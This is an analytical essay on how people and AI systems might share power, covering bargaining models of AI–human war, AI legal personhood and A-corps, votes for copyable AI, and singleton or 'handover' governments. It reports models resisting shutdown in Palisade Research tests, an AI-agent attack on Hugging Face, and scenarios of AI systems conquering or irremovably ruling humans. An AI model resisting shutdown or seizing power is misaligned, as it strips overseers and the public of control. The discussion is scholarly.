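Legal rights and profitable trade do not always prevent conquest. The East India Company had legal rights and traded profitably in India for about 150 years, but it conquered Bengal once trade had made it rich enough to pay for a strong army. It still needed Indian workers and taxpayers afterwards, so even an essential workforce can lose its political power. In Salib and Goldstein's game, peace means that neither side dominates the other, but AI systems might gain more than they would from peace by ruling people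 and keeping them at work.

### More than two parties

Both models treat AI systems as one party. Salib and Goldstein give two reasons this may be realistic. Copies of the first highly capable system might share goals and coordinate, and so behave like a single decision-maker. That system might also attract so much investment that nobody builds a rival. Goldstein also argues that the bargaining problem is the same whether the state faces one powerful system, many copies of it or an alliance of different systems, as long as they have enough power between them.

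Many of the July agents did not join the attack, which is mild evidence against assuming that AI systems would act together. Systems from rival companies might have even less in common. But AI systems might also be better than people at forming alliances. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes AI systems that could make binding commitments to one another that people can't. One system might promise to accept half of a disputed resource if the other's program would do the same, and let the other inspect its workings to confirm the promise. Such alliances might form quickly, but they could also fail. In DiGiovanni's model, two systems may lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70%, and end up in conflict.

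Humans are not a single party either. Salib and Goldstein reply that theorists of war routinely treat whole nations as single players, and that law gives millions of people a shared expectation of what everyone else will do. That is reasonable within one country, where a court could punish a company that deleted an AI system with legal rights, but no such court has authority over governments. Suppose ten governments each have an independent 95% chance of honouring AI systems' rights, and a single attack would end the peace. The chance that peace lasts is only about 60%. With twenty governments it is 36%, which is too low to make trade the better choice if lasting trade is worth 6,000.

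Some leaders might also want a fight. Goldstein notes that a government could blame AI systems for unemployment and attack them as a distraction, which some historians think is why Argentina's rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Other governments might ally with AI systems against rival states, or offer them better terms to attract their work. War between AI and humanity is therefore only one possibility, and probably not the most likely. A conflict with people and AI systems on both sides would be closer to the wars states already fight, though the winning state might owe its victory to AI systems it couldn't control.

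### When one side is far stronger

Goldstein himself says that such models stop applying when AI systems become vastly stronger than people. Humans don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill, because the ants can't do them much harm. In Fearon's terms, the state's chance of winning (p) and the AI systems' losses from war (c2) both approach zero. If each is 0.01, a deal is still possible, but the state can hope for a share of at most 0.02, which is close to surrender.

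Salib and Goldstein reply that moderately powerful AI systems span a wide range of abilities and will probably be the most common kind in the short and medium term. They add that even a superintelligence might have reason to trade if people kept a comparative advantage. The first reply depends on how fast AI improves, since an intelligence explosion could carry a system through that range before courts had enforced any of its contracts. This is another reason to slow AI down, which would give trade time to build trust and governments time to see whether it was working.

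Slowing down would not settle what happens afterwards. To be safe with a much stronger partner, a state would need a promise that still held once the partner had no reason to keep it. Commitments like those in DiGiovanni's model might in theory provide one. In the two-period example, the state would have no reason to fight if the AI systems could bind themselves to leave it 0.35 in the second period. But a commitment is credible only to those who can check it. Two AI systems might be able to verify each other's promises by inspecting each other's workings, but a government that couldn't follow the inspection would have to trust them.

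## Legal status, property and votes for AI systems

A state could rely on an AI system's promises more easily if a court could enforce them. At present no court can, because only a legal person can make a contract, and no court has recognised an AI system as a legal person. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but never published a document confirming this. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, thinks the announcement was probably a publicity stunt.

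A legislature could give AI systems property without giving them votes. Companies already have the first and almost never the second.

### What legal personhood gives its holder

A legal person holds its property, contracts and debts in its own name, so they stay with it even when the people who own or run it change. If a bakery company borrows money and its owner then sells her shares, the company still owes the debt.

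In the standard theory of legal personhood, which Liebman traces to a 1909 book by the American jurist John Chipman Gray, a person is anything that has legal rights or duties. Companies, ships and cities can therefore be legal persons without being conscious. Animals are a difficult case for the theory, because cruelty laws arguably give them rights but American judges refuse to call them persons.

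The legal philosopher Visa Kurki treats personhood as a bundle of separate powers, duties and protections, and a holder may have only some of them. A baby can own property but can't face a criminal charge. American law generally treated enslaved people as property, but courts still punished them for crimes.

If Kurki is right, a legislature could apply only some parts of legal personhood to AI systems. It could let them make contracts but not own land, or make them pay for damage without protecting them from deletion. Slavery also imposed duties without protections, which is a reason for caution if AI systems can suffer.

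### Counting AI systems that copy and merge

Before a court can give an AI system rights or duties, it has to know what counts as one system. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A phone user lets Claude speed up her home internet. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults an OpenAI model and sends small, cheap agents to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to her door because her home has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

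Even counting the AI systems that took part is difficult. The 17 copies might be one agent with a single goal or 17 agents with separate tasks. A developer may also replace a system's parts one at a time until none of the original remains.

A court has to identify the person who set an AI to work so that it can hold that person liable. Arbel and colleagues think the court should also be able to penalise the AI itself, because people can't watch every step their AI agents take. Similarly, a shop can't watch every employee, so the law punishes an employee who attacks a customer even if the shop did nothing wrong.

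Penalties deter only if they fall on the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If courts always punish Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, the courts have to punish both to deter either.

Copies of an AI system could resemble either pair of twins. In tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, models that sometimes resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. The effect was fairly small, but it suggests that some models treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves.

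### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. Two of them had already argued that property rights could help keep the peace between people and AI, but the aim here is to make AI systems answerable for harm. The arrangement has five steps:

1. A person registers an A-corp and appears on a public record as its owner.
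2. She gives a digital key to an AI manager, which can then spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits.
3. The manager gives other AI systems limited permissions, such as a token that allows purchases of up to $100.
4. Banks and sellers check these permissions against a public registry before they deal with an AI system.
5. If an A-corp causes harm, the victim sues it and a court can take its property. The owner loses up to the value of her stake, or more if she ordered the wrongdoing or left the A-corp with too little money.

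Anything an AI system does with the A-corp's credentials counts as the A-corp's own act. The manager therefore has a strong reason to give wide powers only to systems that share its goals, because any other system could spend the money on something else. Suppose one copy of Claude is trying to book a trip to Istanbul and another is trying to book one to Copenhagen. The first might let the second compare airport taxi prices, but not buy the plane tickets.

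A-corps that make bad choices would run out of money for the compute they run on. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with coherent goals, so courts could penalise them without knowing how many AI systems they contain.

This depends on A-corps having enough to lose. Suppose an A-corp worth $50,000 can gain $40,000 from a fraud that does $1 million of damage, with a 10% chance of being caught and losing everything. If it commits the fraud, it ends up with an average of 0.9 × $90,000 = $81,000, which is more than the $50,000 it started with. The fraud would lose it money on average only if it started with more than $360,000. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be aggressive in holding owners responsible, but requiring A-corps to hold a minimum sum or insurance would be simpler.

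They doubt that enough people would register voluntarily, since a money launderer prefers a seller who asks no questions. They therefore want the law to require registration for AI agents that take economically significant actions, and to require businesses to check that the agents are registered. This would have done little about the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents involved bought nothing and ran on OpenAI's own computers. It would be more useful against an escaped copy of an AI system that had to buy computing power, since sellers would have a reason to turn away an unregistered customer.

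### Whether A-corps would speed up disempowerment

Arbel and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their plan for companies run by AI systems could hasten the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The design partly answers this objection because people own every A-corp, so its wealth belongs to someone a government can find and tax. Many writers see an AI system's need for resources as a danger because it gives the system a reason to seize them, but Arbel and colleagues argue that this need also gives the law leverage, since a court can take resources away.

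Ownership may protect people less than it seems. The AI manager would hold the key and might know the business far better than the owner, who could be left with only formal authority and a dividend. A right to take back the key at any time would help if she could find another manager and judge whether it was better.

Competition between A-corps is a more serious worry. It is supposed to make A-corps easy to identify, but it would also favour the AI systems that are hardest to dislodge, because the survivors would be the ones best at gaining and keeping resources.

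However, companies will use AI agents whether or not A-corps exist, and a government is better off knowing who owns the agents. The proposal looks like a sound way to trace harm, but it doesn't limit how much AI-run companies may own. A government worried about disempowerment would need a separate rule for that.

### Companies with no human members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that an AI system may be able to control a company without the law creating a new kind of company for it. He uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form whose members can write most of its internal rules. A person sets up an LLC as its only member, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, and then withdraws from the company. The program then controls a legal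 person, the LLC, without being one itself, and no member remains to overrule it.

Many states base their LLC laws on a model statute that dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Under that rule, Bayern's method works only if the company's own agreement can override it, though two companies might also try to avoid it by becoming each other's only member. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), denied that company law gives AI systems this indirect route to legal status. A judge would probably try to find a reason to agree with him in a case about a company that nobody owned.

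In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted that the method works and was alarmed by it. He expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. He wanted to ban them, but saw that a company could move to whichever state or country had the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues think governments could limit this by denying unregistered AI systems access to American markets and compute.

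A memberless company would also have practical problems, because it would need a registered agent to receive legal papers and could not name an owner if a bank asked for one. The lack of an owner is its main difference from an A-corp, which always has a human owner on record. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise companies whose members govern them through software, so the idea of a legal person that follows a program is no longer unusual.

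### What American states have decided

Idaho passed the first law against AI personhood in 2022. It denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. The first draft said "animals" instead of "nonhuman animals", which would have included people. The bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about an orangutan with legal rights and a planned robot brothel, but knew of no campaign for such rights in Idaho.

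Utah's more detailed 2024 law forbids courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature to grant AI legal personhood, including the kind that companies have, or to recognise it. An AI system therefore can't own property in Utah.

Bayern's method might still work under both the Utah and Idaho laws, because neither clearly prevents a company from owning the warehouse and letting an AI system make every decision about it. Utah's list of excluded things does not mention companies. According to the text in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), Idaho's law protects companies that the state recognised before July 2022, so there is some doubt about later ones.

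The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted such laws. It objects that every one closes the question permanently, but a later legislature can repeal them. The count also overstates the movement's success by including North Dakota. Liebman points out that legislators there removed the ban from the bill, so the law only defines "person" for interpreting the state's code.

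The position in some other states is less settled:

- **Oklahoma:** The House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The bill apparently failed, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on technology in schools as one of the few AI measures the state had adopted.
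- **Tennessee:** The legislature passed a bill that excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person", as JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) lists it among the bills the governor signed, but The Regulatory Review still called it pending in June.
- **Ohio:** A pending bill, Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would declare AI systems nonsentient. It would also deny them legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*. If the final text barred AI managers, it could rule out both the A-corp and Bayern's company.

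In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative in Kentucky, requested a bill for the 2027 session. It would establish that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million.

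Such a law would stop a fraudster from blaming his chatbot, though that defence would be unlikely to succeed anyway. It would not resolve cases where an AI system does something that looks like a crime but no person intended it, a gap that the attack on Hugging Face may have exposed.

Since 1 January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves against a lawsuit for damages by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review. They aren't automatically liable, because they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it. The victim also has to find out whose AI it was, a problem Arbel and colleagues want to solve with a registry.

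### Voters who can be copied

Newark, Delaware, used to let companies vote in some local referendums. In 2018 a property manager who controlled many companies cast 31 votes, and the city then changed its rules. Setting up a company costs little, and copying an AI system could cost even less.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that if AI systems could vote and copy themselves freely, a party could win elections by copying its AI supporters. Democracies give every adult one vote and let people have as many children as they like. These principles are compatible for humans because children take 18 years to grow up and often disagree with their parents.

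Suppose a country has 10 million human voters and gives the vote to 1,000 AI systems, whose number doubles every month. There would be about 8.2 million AI voters after 13 months and 16.4 million after 14, so they would outnumber the human voters in the fourteenth month.

AI systems could decide elections much sooner. If people split 51% to 49%, the winning side leads by 200,000 votes. After eight months there would be 256,000 AI systems, enough to reverse the result if they all voted for the losing side.

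Hardware would eventually limit the number of AI copies, but each copy might need to run only long enough to register and vote. If that cost $1 per copy, someone could buy 10 million votes for $10 million. An 18-year waiting period would only postpone the problem, because the number of copies could keep doubling during the wait. Letting copies vote would therefore give political power to whoever owned the compute.

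### Four ways to limit the AI vote

The table applies each rule to the same country after 14 months.

| Rule | AI votes | AI share of all votes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 16.4 million | 62% | People are in the minority |
| No vote | 0 | 0% | AI systems with interests have no say |
| A bloc capped at a tenth | 1.1 million | 10% | A united bloc decides close elections |
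| One vote per original, shared by its copies | 1,000 | 0.01% | Someone has to decide what counts as an original |
| A separate chamber | None for the human chamber | 0% in the human chamber | Deadlock, or a chamber with little power |

Denying AI systems the vote is the simplest rule and is now the law everywhere, but it would not keep them out of politics. Since 2010, American companies have been free to spend as much as they like on campaigning, as long as they don't coordinate the spending with a candidate, and A-corps might claim the same freedom.

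A cap protects human voters even if AI systems are miscounted, because a mistake would affect only how the bloc divided its own votes. But in the example, if the bloc's tenth of the vote all went one way, it would decide the winner unless one side had more than 55.6% of the human vote. No winner of the American popular vote since 1988 has received that large a share. A party that needed the bloc might also offer to raise the cap.

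Caps on a group's representation can also be unfair. New Zealand created four Māori seats in parliament in 1867, when the Māori population would have justified about 15, and kept the number at four for more than a century.

If votes were tied to origin, all copies of an AI system would share one vote, so there would be no reason to copy a system to gain votes. After 14 doublings, each copy would have 1/16,384 of a vote. But a developer could retrain a model slightly and claim the result as a new original with its own vote. Two copies would also have to share a vote even if they had worked apart for twenty years and had come to disagree.

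A separate chamber would let AI systems debate and propose laws without outvoting anyone. Its effect depends on whether it could also block laws. Cyprus's 1960 constitution let the Greek and Turkish communities each block tax laws, by requiring separate majorities of each community's representatives. The representatives failed to agree on an income tax in 1961, and the arrangement collapsed in violence two years later. A chamber that could only delay laws would be safer for people, but AI systems would have less reason to value it.

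Of these rules, a low cap looks the most workable if a country decides to give AI systems some say in its elections. The constitution would need to protect the cap and give the bloc no role in changing it.

### Whether AI systems ought to have a vote

If AI systems have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for them, then laws on copying and deletion govern their lives. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that the interests of a group without a vote are always in danger of being overlooked. Men who denied women the vote often claimed to look after women's interests but frequently did not. The number of AI systems with interests could also be enormous. Liebman imagines a programmer creating billions of sentient beings with a few keystrokes, and writes that it would be a moral atrocity if they existed mainly to serve and suffer.

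Nobody knows whether current AI systems have interests. The Regulatory Review notes that Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain". A proposed Ohio statute would declare AI nonsentient, but a law can't settle whether that is true.

Having interests is also not enough to justify a vote. Children have interests, and adults represent them. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and appointed people to speak for it. Guardians could similarly represent AI systems in court without giving them any power over elections, although people would still choose the guardians.

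A harder objection to giving AI systems the vote is that developers can influence the systems' preferences through training. A company that built 10 million AI voters who sincerely favoured lower taxes on data centres could win an election without bribing or deceiving anyone. Parents also influence their children's opinions, but each parent raises only a few future voters.

Even if no company shaped the opinions of AI systems, an AI majority would end human self-government in the sense that people could no longer change the rules without the agreement of AI systems. People could still vote and argue, and might sometimes win. Human minorities are often in that position, and can hope to win over part of the majority. This would be harder with an AI majority, because it could add new members faster than people could change anyone's mind.

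A defender of votes for AI systems can answer that self-government belongs to everyone who is governed, human or not, so a society with AI voters would still govern itself. This position is consistent, but it means that humans as a group would no longer be in charge. Whether that would be a wrong or only a loss depends largely on whether the AI systems have interests of their own.

Governments have a reason to wait before giving AI systems the vote, because it would be hard to take back if AI systems became the majority of voters. But the delay would harm AI systems that can suffer, and people who benefit from their work would have a reason to prolong it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed banning all research that could produce sentient AI. A ban would spare governments this choice only if researchers could tell which experiments were risky, and they don't yet agree on how to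 recognise a sentient machine.

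## Forms of government a post-human society could have

Even after deciding whether AI systems could vote, a country would still have to decide who commanded the police and who could change the constitution. Aristotle sorted governments by how many people ruled and by whether they ruled for everyone's benefit or their own. Inoue applies Aristotle's scheme to AI in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*. A single dominant system would be a good monarch if its goals included human welfare and a tyrant otherwise. A few competing AI powers would probably form a self-serving oligarchy. Inoue prefers an "ecosystem" in which people, companies and many AI systems depend on one another and so have to compromise.

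Mutual dependence would protect people, but AI could end it, because AI systems may stop needing human work. Aristotle's scheme also does not address whether anyone could remove a good ruler who turned bad. The four test questions cover this, and the table applies them to five possible orders.

| Order | Who makes the rules | Who enforces them | Who can revise them | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
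| Human states that command AI | Human governments | Police, soldiers and AI systems under human orders | Voters or rulers in each state | People, if another state admits them |
| World government grown from one AI project | The project's board, or its AI | The project's AI systems | Whoever can change the AI's instructions | Nobody |
| Several AI powers in balance | Each power at home, and treaties between them | Each power | Each power at home, and all of them together for treaties | People, if another power admits them |
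| Human governments in form only | AI systems, whose drafts people sign | Mostly AI systems | People on paper, AI systems in practice | People, though other countries may be no different |
| Separate human and AI jurisdictions | People on one side, AI systems on the other | Each side at home | Each side at home | Whoever the other side admits |

### Human states that command AI

Separate states could remain in power, which is the arrangement closest to the present one. This would happen if governments kept control of AI companies and of their own AI systems as both became more powerful. It would last only if no state got far enough ahead to disarm the others and no ruler used AI to make himself impossible to remove.

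*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one country neared a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Data centres are easy to hit, but a rival first has to know what is going on inside them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a secret biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. An AI project could employ far fewer people and leave fewer traces.

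Multi-sovereign deterrence would make cheating easier to spot by putting most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few guarded sites under an international organisation. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 set a precedent by placing the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority, partly so that none of them could secretly rearm. The organisation could cut off a member that broke the rules. Members would keep their own means of halting work at the sites, in case the organisation tried to dominate them.

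One difficulty is deciding how many states it should take to halt the work. Suppose ten states each have a 2% chance a year of trying to halt it for a bad reason, such as blackmail or a false alarm. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of a wrongful halt is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18% a year. If two have to act in the same year, the chance falls to about 2%, but then a state that alone is under threat can't protect itself by halting the work.

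The United States would also have to give up the most, since it has most of the computing power. Smaller states could threaten to act against any project that passed a stated limit, but such threats could start a war. And if better methods keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous system needs, guarding the large sites will gradually stop being enough. The proposal therefore looks most workable in the near future, when governments feel the least pressure to accept it.

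### A world government grown from one AI project

According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, a singleton's top decision-making body must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It must also have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictator, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that nearly everyone followed and enforced. It need not be oppressive, since a machine could keep the peace almost unnoticed and leave everything else to the inhabitants.

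Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. People have organised themselves in larger and larger units, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. Better surveillance and lie detection could make central control easier, although cryptography could make it harder. A group that made a breakthrough in AI could use its lead to keep everyone else from catching up. People might also come to want a singleton because it could end arms races. They would be especially likely to want one after a catastrophe, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

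The historical trend is the weakest of these reasons. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. The argument from an AI lead is stronger, and Forethought sets out in *AGI and World Government* how such a lead could produce a government that nobody had planned:

1. A project builds the first AGI and has to decide whose instructions it will follow. The obvious choice is the project's own board.
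2. The AGI does the research that leads quickly to superintelligence.
3. The board's AI systems become able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and sabotage rival projects.
4. The board decides what happens next. It could publish its models or give them to elected leaders, but nobody could make it do so.

Forethought calls the third step speculative. It also requires other governments not to step in before the project is too strong for them.

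This is why Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to reach the fourth step. The company's own government could take it over first, much as nonplus argues. A government project has no such authority above it, so only other countries could check it, by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until it shared its models. A group of governments would be even harder to check, because it could include every country in the chip supply chain.

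Forethought favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, since the other members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so nobody could gain power by creating more digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to attack. The arrangement would be temporary, and the members would have to renegotiate it after a set number of years.

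Forethought cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a precedent for running an AI project under an interim agreement with a deadline for renegotiation. The American member held about 61% of the votes under Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964 and accepted a ceiling of 40% in the permanent one. But the United States needed partners, because an international call by satellite requires a ground station at each end. An AI project with a decisive lead would not need partners, so its members could rely on the renegotiation only if they had built the deadline into their AI systems' instructions, or if each member could shut the systems down.

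One of Forethought's arguments for leaving out the rest of the world is unconvincing. Forethought measures the gain in moral diversity in powers of ten. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight, and going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one. By this measure, adding nine people to a one-man dictatorship is worth as much as extending representation from 800 million people to 8 billion. The practical argument is better, since the United States would probably refuse to join a project in which the rest of the world could outvote it.

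If a singleton turned out badly, very little would correct it. Bostrom points out that a badly run state loses people to emigration, falls behind its rivals and can copy a neighbour that does better, but a singleton would have no other states to lose people to, compete with or learn from. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside it for this reason. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be stable forever if surveillance and mind control let it stop every internal challenge.

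### Several AI powers in balance

Several AI systems might instead each control their own computers and territory and answer to no human. This could happen if several developers lost control of similarly strong systems, or if rival governments each handed authority to their own AI system. The balance of power between the systems would last only while each could hurt the others badly enough to deter an attack and none outgrew the rest.

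A balance among AI powers protects them from one another, but not necessarily anyone else. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept their gains roughly even by dividing Poland among themselves, and by 1795 no Polish state was left. AI powers could similarly settle their disputes by dividing up land and electricity that people were using. People would be safer if the powers competed for something only people could provide, and if anyone who disliked one power's rules could move to another's territory.

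### Whether competition favours one ruler or many

*Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) argues for having many AI systems, without proposing that they rule anybody. Naam considers concentrated power the greatest risk, so he wants people everywhere to have capable AI. Competition between several companies makes a monopoly less likely, and freely available models make it even less likely. Broad access also lets the people who defend websites use tools as good as the attackers'. Naam would like developers to use their AI systems to check other developers' systems.

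Whether a leader pulls away from its rivals depends on how much a capable AI system speeds up its own improvement. Suppose a leader has 2 units of capability and a follower has 1. Each year, each adds a tenth of its capability raised to the power a.

| a | Leader's growth in the first year | Follower's growth in the first year | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 10% | It narrows |
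| 1 | 10% | 10% | It stays at two to one |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | It widens |

Those who expect one ruler are in effect assuming that a will be above 1 during an intelligence explosion. Those who expect many rulers can reply that followers copy the leader. If a is 2 but the follower also closes a fifth of the gap every year by copying, the follower grows by 30% in the first year, which is faster than the leader. But once the follower has more than 2 units, the leader's research outpaces the copying, and the leader grows faster again unless copying speeds up too.

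The small gaps between today's leading companies are therefore good evidence that copying works now, but weaker evidence that it would work during an intelligence explosion, particularly one that a company kept secret. Rivals could still sabotage the leader before it pulled too far ahead. They might also agree to merge, as Bostrom suggests, because they were tired of an arms race. So competition seems to favour many rulers while progress is gradual and ideas leak, and one ruler if progress becomes very fast and happens in secret.

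Which outcome would be safer is a separate question. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. If 100 groups each ran such a model, with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. A single careful ruler would avoid that risk, but everyone would depend on the ruler being careful.

### Human governments that survive in form

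Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition could also end human rule without any AI system trying to seize power. Dean Ball describes how this might happen in business in *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that gives his own views, not the company's. Once people only slow a company down, its managers and owners have a strong reason to stop steering it. Ball leaves open whether people would then prosper, whether they would all lose their influence, or whether a few would hold extraordinary wealth and power.

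A government could lose control of its decisions in the same way and still keep its parliament and elections. Sahoo expects agencies to lose their expertise as they delegate, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, fears the same for humanity as a whole, according to NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*. This form of government would arise if officials lost the ability to reclaim decisions from AI systems before anyone had a reason to try. It would last as long as the AI systems had some reason to preserve the parliament and elections. Their training might have taught them to respect constitutions, or they might find that people more readily obey laws passed by their own parliament.

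Formal institutions could still matter after losing their real power. From 1603 the Tokugawa shoguns governed Japan while the emperor in Kyoto kept the formal right to appoint them. In 1868 their opponents overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name, but the domains that led the revolt, Satsuma and Chōshū, had armies of their own. A human parliament that had lost its real authority might similarly give people a lawful body to rally around, provided they could still threaten the AI systems, for example by cutting off their electricity.

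### Separate jurisdictions and Hanson's cities of copied minds

People and AI systems might instead govern different places. Goldstein, for example, considers an AI state in Antarctica. People would have to let AI systems hold territory and computers that no human police force could access, or be unable to prevent it.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives the most detailed picture of a society on the machine side of such a border. He assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it as a program before they find another way to build AI that can replace people. He calls the copied mind an "em", short for emulation, and uses standard economics and social science to work out how billions of ems might live.

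Copying an em is cheap, so competition pushes wages down to about what it costs to run one. Employers copy the most productive workers, so most ems descend from fewer than a thousand people. All the copies of one person form a clan. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, so a delay of a tenth of a second on a message from another continent feels like more than a minute and a half. To avoid such delays, ems crowd into a few dense, hot cities full of computers and cooling pipes, where humans would not want to live.

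Clans do much of the governing. Their members understand one another unusually well, which makes it easier for them to trust each other and bargain with outsiders as a group. Hanson suggests that a city could share out space, power and cooling through auctions in which ems bid for combinations of them. It could also choose policies using betting markets, where traders gain or lose money according to how well they predict each policy's results. An em that disliked the rules could send a copy to another city, but only if someone there would run it.

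Humans in this world live outside the cities on income from land and shares. Hanson expects many ems to leave that property alone because seizing it would weaken the laws that protect their own, and he compares them to workers today, who do not rob retired people. But ems would have somewhat less reason for restraint than workers do, because retired people can vote and workers expect to grow old themselves, whereas no em expects to become a human.

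The ems' economic growth is the greater threat to the border. Hanson thinks their economy might double every month or so, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year. Humans could share in this growth through investments, but those would be in the em cities and under em law. Even if the two sides signed a treaty as equals, they would be very unequal within a year, so the border would survive only if the ems chose to respect it.

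The economist Bryan Caplan objected that people would copy only the most docile minds and keep them as slaves. The ems would then have no jurisdiction of their own, and the arrangement would be a form of human command over AI. Hanson's account also applies only partly to the AI systems of 2026, which are not copies of anyone's brain. Like ems, they can be fast, numerous and tied to data centres, but they may not share the human habits that Hanson relies on to protect property.

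### Whether people should accept a ruler they cannot remove

Hanson's humans live well but have no say in the cities that support them. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects to a similar future, which some people in San Francisco regard as one of the better outcomes. She describes a man at a leading AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, which he did not prefer but thought better than everyone dying. Under such a "handover", people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also argues that people who had given up oversight could not know whether the AI still served their interests, and that later generations would lose the choice too (EconoTimes, *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could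 Leave People Without Political Agency*, 2026).

The blogger Scott Alexander defends some forms of handover to AI in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He opposes AI rule that tramples on human interests, but thinks AI rulers might serve those interests well. He sees the state as a service provider, and if robots can collect rubbish more safely than people, they might also legislate better. In one example, a future Claude that can't lie and wants only to serve the public runs for president against ordinary politicians. Alexander asks why anyone would reject it just because it is made of silicon.

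But voters could replace that president at the next election, just as a town can dismiss its rubbish collectors. The comparison fails for the strongest version of handover, which Teslo thinks Alexander favours. In that version, once people are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they tell it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Nobody could then dismiss the AI, so it would be a ruler rather than a service provider.

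Alexander makes a better argument about human rulers. Once AI has replaced the workers and soldiers who might resist a tyrant, requiring several officials to approve orders to the AI army would not prevent a coup, because the officials could carry one out together. Alexander concludes that the AI soldiers should be loyal to democracy, which would already give them some of the state's power. By the same reasoning, a would-be dictator could capture the power to dismiss an AI ruler.

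The choice then depends on which danger is greater. Suppose, for illustration, that an irremovable AI ruler has a 0.5% chance each year of turning harmful, and that a removable one has a 1% chance each year of being replaced by a human dictator. Over a century the risks are about 39% and 63%, so the irremovable ruler looks safer. If the two figures were swapped, it would look more dangerous. Nobody knows either figure, and Teslo's point about oversight means that people would be especially bad at estimating the chance of an AI ruler turning harmful.

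Some objections to a benevolent ruler do not depend on risk. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness lasts only as long as the master wishes. John Stuart Mill thought that even a perfectly good despot would leave his subjects passive, with no reason to think about public affairs. Alexander can reply that bad government causes deaths, and that a proud citizen of a badly run state may be worse off than a contented subject of a well-run one. According to an essay in Forethought's newsletter, AI systems inclined to reflect on morality may also be less likely than humans to commit moral catastrophes, and the present course could leave vast numbers of digital minds without rights.

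One reader of Forethought's newsletter distinguished between control over one's own life and control over society's biggest questions, and pointed out that most people already lack the second. A benevolent AI might leave everyone free to choose a job, a home and a religion. But voters can together dismiss a government, even though each one decides almost nothing, and they would lose that power under a ruler they could not remove.

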